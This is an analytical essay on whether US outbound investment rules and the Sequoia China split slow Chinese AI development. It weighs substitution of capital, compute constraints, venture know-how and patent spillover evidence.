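# Whether Cutting Off US Capital and Know-How Slows Chinese AI Development

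## The question and how it can be tested

Since 2 January 2025, a US Treasury Department regulation known as the outbound investment rule has barred Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence, semiconductors or quantum technology, and has required them to report certain others. The government could already restrict what Americans sell to China, through export controls, and what Chinese buyers acquire in the United States, through the review committee CFIUS. The outbound rule also covers the money Americans put into Chinese companies and any help that comes with it.

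Supporters expect the rule to slow Chinese AI because companies will have less to spend and will lose advice, contacts and standing that other investors cannot supply. Critics reply that China has plenty of its own capital, from state funds, large technology companies and rich founders, and that Chinese AI laboratories are short of chips, not money. One of the supporters' reasons could hold without the other. American money might be easy to replace and American advice hard, in which case the rule would work mainly by cutting off the advice.

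### What an investor supplies

A venture fund collects money from institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and insurers. These investors, called limited partners, leave the management to the venture firm. The firm buys shares in young companies, usually over several rounds, and gets its money back when a company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. If a start-up raises $20 million by selling a fifth of its shares, the round values it at $100 million. The investor often gets a seat on the board as well.

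Chinese start-ups have drawn on dollar funds, which raise their money mostly from foreign institutions, and on yuan funds, which raise it mostly from Chinese ones. Americans can therefore be involved in a deal in several ways. An American firm may buy the shares directly, an American endowment may be a limited partner in a fund that a Chinese team runs from Beijing, or an American citizen may be a partner in a fund that holds no American money.

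Besides money, an investor may supply know-how, meaning managerial advice, contacts, help with hiring and access to markets. An investment also has a certification effect. Engineers, customers and later investors who cannot judge a start-up's technology can see that a firm with a good record has chosen it, which makes them more willing to join, buy from or finance the start-up. The US government's case for restricting investment relies heavily on these benefits. The U.S. Department of the Treasury wrote in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the document that contains the 2025 rule, that American investments are "often more valuable than their capital alone". Among the intangible benefits, the department lists a higher profile for the company, help with running it, introductions to other investors and to skilled staff, entry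 to new markets and easier fundraising later.

Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, estimated how much founders value what investors provide beyond money. Hsu studied start-ups that had several offers in their first professional round, which made it possible to compare different investors' offers for the same company. Founders were three times as likely to accept offers from venture firms with a high reputation, and those firms got their shares 10 to 14 percent cheaper. At a 12 percent discount, a founder would accept $8.8 million from a well-known firm for a stake that a little-known one would buy for $10 million. But Hsu measured the value of an investor's reputation, which a Chinese firm could also have. If a Chinese venture firm has the same standing with Chinese engineers, customers and later investors, a founder would lose fairly little by being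 cut off from an American one.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics raised a similar doubt in an interview that Schneider and Hauser (2023) published as *Outbound Investment Controls*. He called capital "pretty interchangeable" and said he had seen no rigorous argument that American venture firms gave Chinese companies a large boost through know-how and networks. He suggested that a Chinese investor who had trained for years at an American firm might do as well. Schneider answered that the most sought-after Chinese companies kept taking American money, so they presumably benefited from it. But the benefit may just have been a better price. Repeating Hsu's comparison with American and Chinese funds bidding for the same Chinese start-up could distinguish between these explanations.

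### What the rules cut off, and what they leave open

The 2025 rule bans Americans from some deals and requires them to report others to Treasury within 30 days of closing. For AI, the distinction depends mostly on computing power. *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bars Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI system if training it takes more than 10^25 computational operations (10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences), or if it is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. If the system takes more than 10^23 operations but doesn't fall under the ban, the investment only has to be reported. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second reach 10^25 in about 29 days. In semiconductors, the ban covers chip-design software, equipment for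 making chips in volume, advanced chips and advanced packaging, while deals involving less advanced chips must be reported. If the Chinese company is on one of several US blacklists, deals that would otherwise only need a report are also banned. An American partner in a foreign fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American fund, or take part in the negotiations or paperwork.

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act extends the programme beyond China to five more countries, including Russia and Iran, adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors covered, and leaves the technical definitions to Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Treasury proposed its definitions on 22 October 2026,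 and for AI they are far stricter than the current rules. *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the proposal would replace the present tiers with a ban on investing in companies that develop any AI system. (The draft uses the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence system".) According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because the technology moves too fast for one number to identify the advanced models, and the new definition would also cover agent software, robots and autonomous vehicles. Treasury would also widen the test of who counts as Chinese, which Rhodium Group connects with Treasury's difficult review of American investment in Manus, a start-up that had moved to Singapore.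 Comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026, the statute requires a final rule by 13 March 2027, and the 2025 rule applies until then, as the law firm Dechert notes in *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

Treasury's rule still lets Americans buy publicly traded shares in Chinese AI and chip companies, on any exchange and in any currency. They may hold a limited partner's stake of up to $2 million in a fund that makes otherwise forbidden investments, or a larger stake if the fund agrees by contract to keep their money out of those investments. They may also honour binding commitments made before January 2025. The exceptions for shares and fund stakes lapse if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder. This fits the rule's purpose, since Treasury wants to stop investors who sit on boards and make introductions, and worries less about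 those who own index funds. The October proposal keeps this approach. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that it would apply only above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

### The case for denial and the case against

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional commission in 2024 that leaving American investment unrestricted made every other control pointless. The United States refuses to sell China certain technologies or let Chinese companies buy them, yet American funds could pay to develop the same technologies in China. In *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing* (2024), Scissors asked Congress to name three to six critical sectors and ban all American investment in them that might assist China, including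 investment in shares. He preferred to target sectors rather than companies because the Chinese state can move assets from a blacklisted company to another. Chorzempa, though sceptical about know-how, had described the same loophole a year earlier. Americans could not send chip-design software to China but could finance a Chinese company that was trying to write it, and if the company succeeded, the export control would no longer be effective.

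This is hard to fault as an argument about consistency, but it does not show how much Chinese development would slow. Scissors described the benefits as potential and complained, with reason, that Treasury published no breakdown by sector of American portfolio investment in China. He also expected that new American investment in Chinese semiconductors might fall to zero by 2027 because Chinese output would exceed demand. If that is right, Chinese chipmaking, or at least the less advanced part of it, could do without American money.

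Scissors and Treasury disagree most about the exception for publicly traded shares. At the end of 2022, Americans held about $910 billion of Chinese and Hong Kong securities, against $215 billion of direct investment, so on Scissors's figures Treasury exempted the larger sum. But someone who buys shares on an exchange usually buys them from another shareholder, so the company receives none of the money. It gains only indirectly, when a higher share price lets it raise more from each new share it issues. Dollar for dollar, the exempt money probably matters less than direct investment, as Scissors concedes on the narrower point of technology transfer.

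Zachary Arnold, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had given the same commission a different view three years earlier. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021), he said that capital, and American capital in particular, was "not currently a limiting factor in China's technology industry", and that foreign expertise mattered more. Foreign direct investment in the whole Chinese information technology sector was a little over $11 billion in 2018, while Chinese AI companies alone raised over $12 billion from venture and private equity investors that year. Arnold expected other investors to fill the gap quickly if Americans had to sell their small stakes in companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and he thought the state would probably step in if a strategic company were in real trouble.

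This testimony is weaker evidence today for two reasons. First, Arnold was most confident about companies on the mainland exchanges, and allowed that broader restrictions might have more impact, though Arnold thought money from elsewhere would weaken their effect too. Second, by Arnold's account, an advanced model in 2021 needed millions of dollars' worth of energy and computing time. That cost has since risen enormously, so a finding that capital was not the limiting factor then may not hold now.

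Arnold's point about expertise only partly supports the case for denial. The rule aims at know-how as well as money, but Arnold mostly had in mind the expertise of experienced chip engineers whom Chinese firms recruit from Taiwan and elsewhere, and of Chinese-born researchers who return after studying and working in the United States. A ban on venture deals stops investors' advice, which is a much smaller part of what Chinese companies learn from abroad, but it does not stop either of these groups.

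In the interview with Schneider and Hauser, Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned that the United States sees less of Chinese technology once its investors leave. Scissors finds it absurd to invest for the sake of this knowledge, because private firms would not share it with policymakers anyway.

### Substitution and the binding constraint

Some simple arithmetic helps to keep the disagreement in order. Let L be the money that American investors withdraw and s the share of it that other investors replace. The company then loses

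L(1 − s).

If Americans withdraw $100 million and a Chinese state fund and a technology company together invest $80 million in its place, then s, the ratio of replacement money to withdrawn money, is 0.8 and the loss is $20 million. s can also exceed 1. If a government reacts to American pressure by investing more than the Americans took out, the loss is negative.

The formula's inputs are hard to measure. L includes money that Americans would have invested without the rule, which nobody can observe. The variable s counts dollars regardless of when they arrive or on what terms, but replacement money may come a year late, or with a clause requiring the founder to buy back the shares if the company misses a target. Know-how and certification have no unit of measurement, so one has to judge their replacement separately, and it may well be far less complete than the replacement of money.

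Even a real loss of money need not slow an AI laboratory. It matters only if money is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output, so that more of any other input changes little. For computing power, the largest need of a laboratory that trains big models, this comes to

usable compute = min(B/p, Q),

where B is the budget for chips, p the price of a chip and Q the number of chips the laboratory can obtain at all, given export controls and what Chinese factories make. B/p is what it can afford. It ends up with whichever number is smaller.

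A hypothetical laboratory has $1 billion to spend on chips that cost $20,000 each. It can afford 50,000 chips but can find only 20,000. If American investors withdraw $500 million and others replace 60 percent of it, the budget falls to $800 million. The laboratory can then afford 40,000 chips, but it still gets 20,000. Even if nobody replaced the money, it could afford 25,000 and would still get 20,000. The withdrawal would reduce its compute only if the budget fell below $400 million, the price of 20,000 chips.

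If 60,000 chips are available and everything else stays the same, the laboratory can afford 50,000 before the cutoff. Afterwards it can afford 40,000, a fifth fewer, if others replace part of the American money, or 25,000 if no one does.

These situations are sharply distinct only if Q is fixed, and money can raise it. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy enough advanced chips at home can rent time on them in data centres in other countries. Suppose it gets 20,000 chips at home for $400 million and can rent the equivalent of further chips abroad at $40,000 each. A budget of $1 billion leaves $600 million, enough to rent 15,000 more, while a budget of $800 million leaves enough for only 10,000.

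| Chips the laboratory can obtain | Compute before the cut | After the cut, s = 0.6 | After the cut, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 60,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| 20,000 at home, more by renting abroad | 35,000 | 30,000 | 22,500 |

So the critics' argument that chips are the real shortage supports their conclusion only if laboratories cannot get around the shortage by spending more. If they can, chip restrictions make money more important, because each extra unit of compute costs more. The formula also leaves out salaries. A laboratory with more cash than it can spend on chips can still use it to retain researchers, so a funding cut may lead some of them to leave even if it doesn't reduce the laboratory's compute.

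### Why before and after is a poor comparison

Comparing Chinese AI investment, or Chinese AI models, before and after January 2025 cannot isolate the rule's effect, because too much else happened in the years around it. In 2021 Beijing was cracking down on its own technology companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, lost $570 billion in market value from its 2020 peak after regulators went after it, by Scissors's count. In the same period, Chinese companies largely lost the option of listing in New York, as Beijing began to vet foreign listings for data security and American regulators threatened to remove companies whose auditors they could not inspect. A venture fund that sees no way to sell its shares later has reason to stop buying them, whatever Treasury does. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which slows laboratories directly.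 A simple before-and-after comparison would lead us to attribute the effects of these other causes, known as confounders, to the rule.

American investors were leaving well before there was a rule. Their holdings of Chinese securities fell from $1.4 trillion in 2020 to $910 billion in 2022, partly because prices fell, and Arnold had already seen a decline in American venture deals before 2021. Arnold's list of causes includes worries about overvaluation, the pandemic, the growth of China's own capital markets, and state-subsidised loans and equity that displaced foreign capital. The last cause complicates any measurement of substitution, because state money would rise as American money fell whether it had driven the American money out or come in to fill a gap.

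The rule's effect also has no clear starting date. President Biden signed the order behind the rule in August 2023, about 17 months before it took effect in January 2025, so investors had time to sell or rearrange their holdings. The exception for old commitments then let some money flow afterwards. Also in January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model that set off a rush of interest in Chinese AI, which may have hidden any decline in investment the rule caused. Treasury's own records do not help much. The U.S. Department of the Treasury reports in *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) that it received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. Because deals that investors dropped leave no notification, the small number could mean either that the rule deterred Americans or that few were interested in these companies to begin with.

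Economists often study this question with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. In a hypothetical case, American deals with Chinese AI companies fall from 100 a year to 40, while deals with Chinese consumer companies, which the rule does not cover, fall from 100 to 60. The crackdown and the closed listing routes hurt both groups, so economists subtract the consumer companies' fall of 40 from the AI companies' fall of 60 and attribute the remaining 20 lost deals to the rule. This works only if deals in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Chip controls affect AI companies but not consumer companies such as bubble tea makers, so they may have caused some of those 20 lost deals.

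The history of a single company is less tidy as evidence but can be more exact. It sometimes shows which investor left a funding round, who bought the shares instead, on what terms and how many months later. The choice of company matters a great deal, because a laboratory that grew on its founder's own money shows that Chinese AI can advance without American investors, but not what happens to a company that had them and lost them.

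## Sequoia China: what American investors brought and what stayed

Sequoia Capital, a Californian venture firm founded in 1972, entered China in 2005 by setting up an affiliate with local investors. Neil Shen, who studied at Yale, has run the affiliate for nearly all of its existence. According to TechNode's *Sequoia Capital to split China and India-Southeast Asia operations amid geopolitical challenges* (2023), it had backed more than 1,200 Chinese companies by 2023. These include ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and PDD, the parent of the shopping site Temu. In June 2023 Sequoia announced that its American and Chinese businesses would separate. The Chinese business now operates independently as HongShan (Chinese for "redwood"), or HSG.

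Sequoia China comes close to a direct test of the know-how argument. The Chinese venture team had American money, American colleagues and an American name, then lost the colleagues and the name within a few months while little else about it changed.

### A Chinese team in an American family

*Letter to Sequoia Capital* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how the two businesses fitted together. It was written by two critics of the arrangement, Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the chairman and the senior Democrat of a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to the letter, each of Sequoia's five entities had its own investment committee to choose which companies to back. About 20 percent of the carry, the share of the profit that a fund's managers keep, went to Sequoia's central organisation, which paid common expenses from it and divided the rest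 among senior partners. If a Chinese deal earned its managers $50 million, about $10 million went to the central organisation. A compliance office in California checked every deal against US law, and Sequoia's finance chief and legal counsel kept some authority over the foreign arms even after those arms had hired their own staff.

Sequoia's Indian arm, which left at the same time and is now Peak XV (2023), also said that the American, Chinese and Indian businesses had made investment decisions independently from the start. A firm leaving a politically awkward group has reason to say this, but the committee agreed.

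Shen's team, not the American partners, therefore chose Sequoia China's companies, and presumably also gave them most of their day-to-day advice. The American financial contribution is much clearer. According to Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi, 60 to 70 percent of Sequoia China's limited partners were American for most of its existence, and about half were in 2023. They seem to have counted investors rather than dollars, so the American share of the money could be higher or lower. Chen reports in *Sequoia China raises $9 bn as investors flock to big funds* that the firm raised about $9 billion in 2022 from pension funds, endowments and family offices in the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

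### What the companies received

Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi's committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP, later examined five American venture firms, including Sequoia. According to its report, *The CCP's Investors* (2024), the firms not only funded Chinese companies but also helped them expand abroad, advised their managers, found staff for them, and gave them credibility with other investors and industry partners.

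Evidence about Sequoia itself is limited. Sequoia invested over $1 billion in ByteDance. After the federal government began investigating TikTok in 2020, Sequoia's American partner Doug Leone reportedly pressed officials for a solution that would keep the app running in the United States. Sequoia China also helped 4Paradigm, an AI company that has worked for the Chinese military, raise $700 million.

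The committee had better evidence on Walden International, a Californian firm that invests heavily in chip companies. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, had run Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, and sat on the boards of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and AMEC, which makes chipmaking equipment. AMEC's chief executive had never led a company before. Tan has said that he advised AMEC on strategy, business planning and building a team, brought in new shareholders and partners, and helped develop its customers and markets.

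GGV Capital, another of the five, ran a finance training programme with Tsinghua University for companies in its network and had a team for recruiting, marketing and business development. One of its Chinese portfolio companies said that GGV's American partners brought start-ups to Silicon Valley and made introductions there. A GGV partner told the committee he was "a part time therapist" to founders, for example when they had to lay people off.

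Nearly all of this evidence comes from venture firms describing their own services, and the committee that collected it wanted Congress to restrict them. It is good evidence that the firms provided this help. The committee did not try to determine whether the companies would have hired more slowly or found fewer customers without it.

Some of this help is easier to replace than the rest. A Chinese investor can recruit engineers in Beijing, prepare a founder for the next funding round and give advice during lay-offs, and at Sequoia China a Chinese team probably did most of this already. Tan's knowledge of the chip-design industry is harder to replace, and Leone's lobbying needed an American with access in Washington. I therefore expect the loss of American help to hurt mostly companies that sell abroad or depend on foreign technology, and to matter much less to an AI laboratory with Chinese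 engineers and Chinese customers.

The certification effect seems to have stayed in China as well. The Bamboo Works' *Sequoia China stands tall on its own as HongShan* describes the firm's Chinese name as synonymous with private equity among the country's entrepreneurs, and Shen as one of China's best-known venture capitalists. Chinese engineers deciding whether to join a start-up see the same name as before, while American customers who might have recognised Sequoia now see a different one.

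### The separation

Sequoia's leaders told their limited partners that the split would take effect by 31 March 2024. In their letter, quoted in *Sequoia shifts to independent partnerships, separate brands* (Burroughs, 2023), they cited the growing complexity of a decentralised business, "market confusion" over the shared name, and conflicts between companies that different arms had backed. The International Bar Association's *Investment* also lists the colder political climate as a reason.

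Sequoia announced the split two months before President Biden signed the order that led to Treasury's rule, so the rule cannot have forced it. But investors were expecting an order, so the split may be an early effect of the policy.

| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of companies | Its own investment committee | Its own investment committee |
| Leader | Neil Shen | Neil Shen |
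| Chinese name | HongShan | HongShan |
| English name | Sequoia Capital China | HongShan, later HSG |
| Carry | About 20 percent to the Sequoia family | Nothing to the Sequoia family |
| Compliance | Central office in California | Its own responsibility |
| American limited partners | About half of the total | Free to stay, within US rules |

HongShan also kept the portfolio, and the *About Us* page on its website counts every company backed since 2005 as the firm's own. But The Information reported in June 2023 that Sequoia's American partners and institutional investors could still profit from earlier stakes such as ByteDance, presumably through money they had put into the China funds.

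The separation also worked against the policy's purpose, because the American parent had supplied some restraint along with its help. In the summer of 2022 Sequoia began to screen its affiliates' new investments in Chinese chip, quantum and aerospace companies. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi expected HongShan to drop the screening once it was independent. In January 2024 The Information reported that HongShan had invested in a Chinese rival to the chipmaker Nvidia, the latest of several investments in domestic AI.

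That fits their prediction but hardly proves it. Sequoia China made as many as 40 chip investments in the early 2020s, while it was still part of the American firm, so its parent may never have restrained it much.

### Where HongShan's money comes from now

Sequoia China managed $56 billion at the time of the split, according to Quartz's *Sequoia was rattled by geopolitics*. HongShan reports managing over $61 billion as of April 2026 and having backed more than 1,700 companies, about 500 more than in 2023. A firm in serious trouble would not have backed 500 more companies. The growth in assets is weaker evidence, because assets under management include the estimated value of old holdings. If ByteDance's valuation rises, the total rises too, even if HongShan has raised no new money.

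New American money had become scarce before the separation was complete. In June 2023 Osawa, in *U.S. Investors Are Bailing Out of China Funds*, reported that the University of Chicago, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and other large endowments and foundations had told Chinese fund managers that they were halting investments in the country. Public pension funds had largely pulled back too. Sequoia China was already making fewer deals. Quartz counted 62 in the year to mid-2023, down 65 percent from 177 the year before. The firm still had the Sequoia name then, so losing the name did not cause the fall.

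While the split was under way, HongShan sought about 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) from Chinese backers, including the Hangzhou city government, The Information reported. It raised about $2.5 billion, according to *Sequoia Capital's former China unit raises new $2.5bn start-up fund* (July 2024). That was close to the target but well below the 28 billion yuan it had raised in 2021. Raising that much was unusual at a time when many local governments were deep in debt, and a less famous firm might not have managed it.

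How HongShan runs its funds matters more for the know-how argument than their size. Overlapping teams manage the dollar and yuan funds, which an unnamed source in the same article called "very different animals under the same leadership". The dollar fund takes part in fewer deals and is cautious about sensitive industries, while the yuan fund can invest in them more easily. So a chip start-up that the dollar fund cannot back may still get Chinese money from the yuan fund and nearly the same know-how, through advice from people who spent years at Sequoia.

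Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi worried instead that American institutions would keep financing HongShan's sensitive deals as limited partners, which a rule aimed at venture firms would not cover. The 2025 rule closed much of that gap by placing conditions on larger fund stakes. But those conditions cover only the American institution's own money, so the same managers can still make a forbidden deal with money from other investors.

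### GGV and Lightspeed China

GGV's US and Chinese operations were more closely integrated than Sequoia's, so its split should have done more harm. By 2014, about half of GGV's partners reportedly worked in China, and in 2018 a managing partner said that, unlike other American venture firms, GGV was "one fund" across the two countries. A Chinese founder could get help from the investing partner's American colleagues.

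GGV announced its separation in 2023, shortly after the House Select Committee on the CCP began investigating it. The committee found that a GGV managing partner had overseen the associated yuan funds, which began in 2017, and that at least two other partners had worked on both the yuan and the dollar funds. Those yuan funds are now Jiyuan Capital, which the committee names as a backer of Moore Threads, an AI chipmaker that the US blacklisted in October 2023. As at HongShan, people with experience of both kinds of fund had been running yuan money for years before the firms separated.

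A third firm, Lightspeed China Partners, changed its name much later, becoming Luminous Ventures in October 2025. DealStreetAsia's *Luminous Ventures raises over $730m for latest USD, RMB funds* (2026) reports that it closed an oversubscribed dollar fund of $460 million the following spring. A Chinese team without a well-known American name could therefore still raise dollars more than a year after the outbound rule took effect. Those dollars may not have come from Americans, since investors in the Gulf and Singapore also have dollars. One fund is also weak evidence about the national total, which has fallen sharply.

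### How much American money went into Chinese AI

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called GGV the American firm "most active in financing Chinese AI companies", in a study that the law firm Foley & Lardner quotes. CSET used Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up deals, and found 2,299 investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. American investors took part in 401 of these deals, or 17 percent, and there were 167 such investors. The 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, out of $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in all.

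The $40.2 billion is the full value of every round with at least one American investor, so Americans did not necessarily supply 37 percent of the money. If a company raises $500 million, with $20 million from an American fund and the rest from Chinese investors, the whole $500 million goes into the total. Databases often record who joined a round but not how much each investor paid, and CSET could not say what part of the $40.2 billion was American. If Americans supplied a quarter of the money in these rounds, they contributed about $10 billion, or 9 percent of the $110 billion. If they supplied half, they contributed 18 percent.

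The total could also miss American money. If a California pension fund invests through a Chinese venture firm, it does not appear as an investor in the start-up, although its money ends up there. The total also depends heavily on how a database classifies a firm like Sequoia China, with an American name, a Chinese team and limited partners from both countries and elsewhere.

The 401 rounds averaged about $100 million, against $37 million for the others, though these figures are rough because some deals have no published price. Supporters of restrictions could argue from this gap that an American investor attracts others. It could also mean that Americans preferred large rounds. Some of the gap would appear even if nationality played no part in who joined, because a round with 15 investors is more likely to include an American than a round with two.

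Of the deals without American investors, 92 percent involved only Chinese investors. These made up roughly three quarters of all deals, so most Chinese AI start-ups in those years raised their money without Americans. But 91 percent of the deals with American investors came at the venture stage, when a company may have a few employees and no revenue. Advice and introductions should matter most at that stage, so the dollar amounts may understate what the Americans contributed.

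Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reached a similar judgement using PitchBook, another database. American investment in the technologies the outbound order covers was small. Nearly all of it was venture capital, and most of that went to semiconductors. Investment outside semiconductors was only about $700 million in 2020. Her figure is far below CSET's, partly because she counted narrow categories such as generative AI, while CSET counted all AI companies. By 2023, American venture capital, private equity and acquisition investment in China had fallen to 30 percent of its 2021 value.

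She also found that Americans supplied more than half of foreign investment of this kind. If they leave, European and Japanese investors are unlikely to fill the gap, and most of the replacement would have to come from China.

### Choosing good companies and improving them

The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes research which found that companies with a foreign venture investor are more likely to list abroad and to work with prestigious law firms, banks and accountants. That could be because foreign investors improve companies, but it could equally be because they are good at choosing them, or because companies that wanted to list in New York looked for an American investor first.

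Skill at picking start-ups could make American backing appear to double a company's chance of reaching a stock exchange, even if the backing itself had no effect. In a hypothetical example, strong start-ups list 40 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent, whoever invests in them. Two thirds of the companies that American firms choose are strong, compared with one sixth of those that other firms choose. As a result, 30 percent of the American-backed companies list, compared with 15 percent of the others.

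A ban on American investment makes Chinese companies worse if American firms mostly improve the companies they back. But if the firms mostly choose companies that would have been strong anyway, a ban takes away their money and endorsement.

The split at Sequoia could, in principle, be used to test whether the American colleagues improved the Chinese companies. The companies in Sequoia China's portfolio in June 2023 all lost the American connection at once, regardless of how good they were. One could compare their later hiring, foreign sales and fundraising with those of similar companies whose investors had always been Chinese. If the American colleagues had been improving companies, the first group should fall behind. The comparison would be imperfect, because HongShan's companies probably seek business abroad more than most and so would suffer more from any worsening of relations with the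 United States. It would still be better evidence than a list of services.

### What Americans learned

Investors bring home some of what they learn from the companies they back, and a ban stops this too. Qiu measured this effect in *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* using patents, which must cite the earlier inventions they build on. The study covers first investments by American venture firms in 776 foreign companies in 28 countries between 2000 and 2017. The main test uses 302 of these deals and 1,118 patents that the companies had filed at least four years before the Americans invested. The investors could not have influenced those inventions, so any change in citations reflects who knew about them.

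Qiu matched each patent with others from the same country, technical field and application year whose owners never received such an investment, then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. Before the deal, a patent had an 18.9 percent chance of receiving an American citation in a given year. After the deal, that chance rose by 3.51 percentage points more than it did for the matched patents.

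The selection problem comes up here as well, since American investors may pick companies whose patents were about to become important anyway. Qiu's answer is to look at citations from third countries, meaning neither the United States nor the company's own. If the patents were simply better, inventors in those countries should also have cited them more. They did not. Subtracting the third-country effect, which is close to zero, from the American one leaves an estimate of about the same size:

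effect of the American link = change in US citations − change in third-country citations,

where each change is measured against the matched patents.

A second possibility is that investors foresaw which technologies American companies would soon want. To test this, Qiu looked at which American companies cited the foreign patent. Companies whose investors had invested alongside the venture firm before became 2.6 points more likely to cite it than the most distant companies, on a base of 2.83. Companies that only shared a city with the venture firm showed no such rise. General American demand would not follow the investors' contacts so closely, so this is fairly strong evidence that the knowledge spread through those contacts. Closely connected companies also filed about 10 percent more patents than less connected ones, and 22 percent more in the foreign company's fields.

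How far this applies to Chinese AI is less certain. The estimate is an average across countries, and although mainland China is among the ten with the most deals in the sample, most of the other nine are rich economies. Every company in the sample already held or had applied for American patents, but many AI start-ups never apply for one. And when a Chinese laboratory publishes its models for anyone to download, American engineers can study them whether or not the laboratory has American investors. The United States probably does lose from a ban, but less in AI than Qiu's average suggests.

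Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi feared that HongShan, once it no longer had to avoid conflicts with its American sister firm, might invest more in Silicon Valley start-ups and learn from them. Qiu's results make this more plausible, because there is no obvious reason why investors' contacts should carry knowledge only to the United States. However, the US government can review such investments, and HongShan lists offices in London, Tokyo and Singapore but none in America.

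### What a ban can still take away

Washington cannot withdraw what Shen's team learned in 18 years at Sequoia. The people who know how to judge a founder or prepare a listing still work in China and are training younger colleagues there. The House Select Committee on the CCP conceded as much about the past: "This bell cannot be unrung." It argued for a ban to keep American money and expertise from the next generation of companies.

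Some of that expertise will become outdated. Experience in hiring and managing people lasts, but contacts at American companies weaken as people change jobs, and knowledge of what American customers want is soon out of date. Qiu assumes that a joint investment keeps investors connected for only ten years. On that assumption, the contacts that HongShan's partners made before 2024 would largely lapse by the mid-2030s.

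A ban may also miss some of the know-how it is meant to stop. Bauerle Danzman warned that influence in China often works informally, so a rule based on board seats and special rights will miss some of it. Investors who wanted to stay involved could move into consulting, lending or university research. She proposed that Treasury instead ask whether an American was giving a company management expertise or taking part in its important decisions.

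A founder who starts an AI company in Beijing today can still get advice, introductions and a respected name from HongShan, but has lost an easy route to American customers and colleagues. That loss matters a good deal to a company that wants to sell abroad. Capital may also have become more expensive. A rival investor quoted in *Sequoia Capital's former China unit raises new $2.5bn start-up fund* thought the new yuan fund put HongShan in a strong position to get favourable terms from founders short of cash. With fewer dollar funds bidding, a founder may have to give up a quarter of the company for the same sum that once required a fifth. That hurts the founder, but the company still has as much to spend on engineers and chips.

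## Government guidance funds: whether state money replaces foreign money

HongShan's appeal to Hangzhou's city government was not unusual, because Chinese venture firms often raise money from the state, usually through government guidance funds. These funds invest in companies, directly or through other funds, to serve industrial policy. Their nominal size is far larger than the foreign investment they might replace. But state money replaces lost foreign investment only if the state spends more than it otherwise would have, and if the companies that lost foreign investors can get the money on acceptable terms.

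### How much foreign money left

Rounds with a foreign investor made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 and roughly 20 percent in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Like CSET's total for American deals, these shares count the whole value of each round, including any Chinese money in it. Ant Group, a payments company, raised $14 billion in 2018 from investors that included Americans, according to Navas and Gao's *Examining US Investments in China* (2023). Without that round, the 2018 share would be about 49 percent.

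The dollar amounts are more revealing. Gao (2024), in *2024 Greater China Private Capital Breakdown*, gives the total value of venture deals in Greater China from PitchBook's data. Applying Wang's shares to those totals gives these rough amounts:

| Venture deals, $ billion | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 126 | 64 |
| Rounds with a foreign investor | 69 | 13 |
| Rounds without one | 57 | 51 |

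Total funding in rounds with a foreign investor fell by about $56 billion. Funding in rounds without one fell too, so five years into the foreign retreat, the totals show no sign that Chinese investors have replaced the lost money.

Funding fell further the following year. When Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) appeared, start-ups had raised only $26 billion that year, over 82 percent below the 2021 peak. Yuan funds were pulling back along with foreign ones, and investors mostly blamed Xi Jinping's crackdown on technology companies and share offerings. Wang adds that new rules on asset management in 2018 had already cut off the largest source of private Chinese money. Foreign and Chinese investors therefore left partly for the same reasons, so American policy explains only some of the gap.

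Dollar funds shrank even faster than foreign participation in deals. Their share of Chinese venture fundraising fell from nearly 14 percent in 2021 to 1.3 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Zero2IPO in China Daily's *Dollar funds driving China VC charge*. Caixin Global's *China Private Equity Enters Consolidation Phase as Fundraising Crunch Persists* (2026) reports that they raised about $4 billion in all of 2025. Some managers have since kept American investors by setting up a separate fund for them that stays out of restricted industries, according to Bloomberg's *China Venture Capital Boosting Parallel Funds for US Investors* (2026).

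The total value of rounds with an American venture investor had already fallen to $3.93 billion in 2023, less than half the 2022 figure, according to S&P Global (2024). There was therefore fairly little existing investment left to stop when the outbound investment rule took effect. The rule may have a larger effect by keeping out money that would otherwise have returned with the AI boom.

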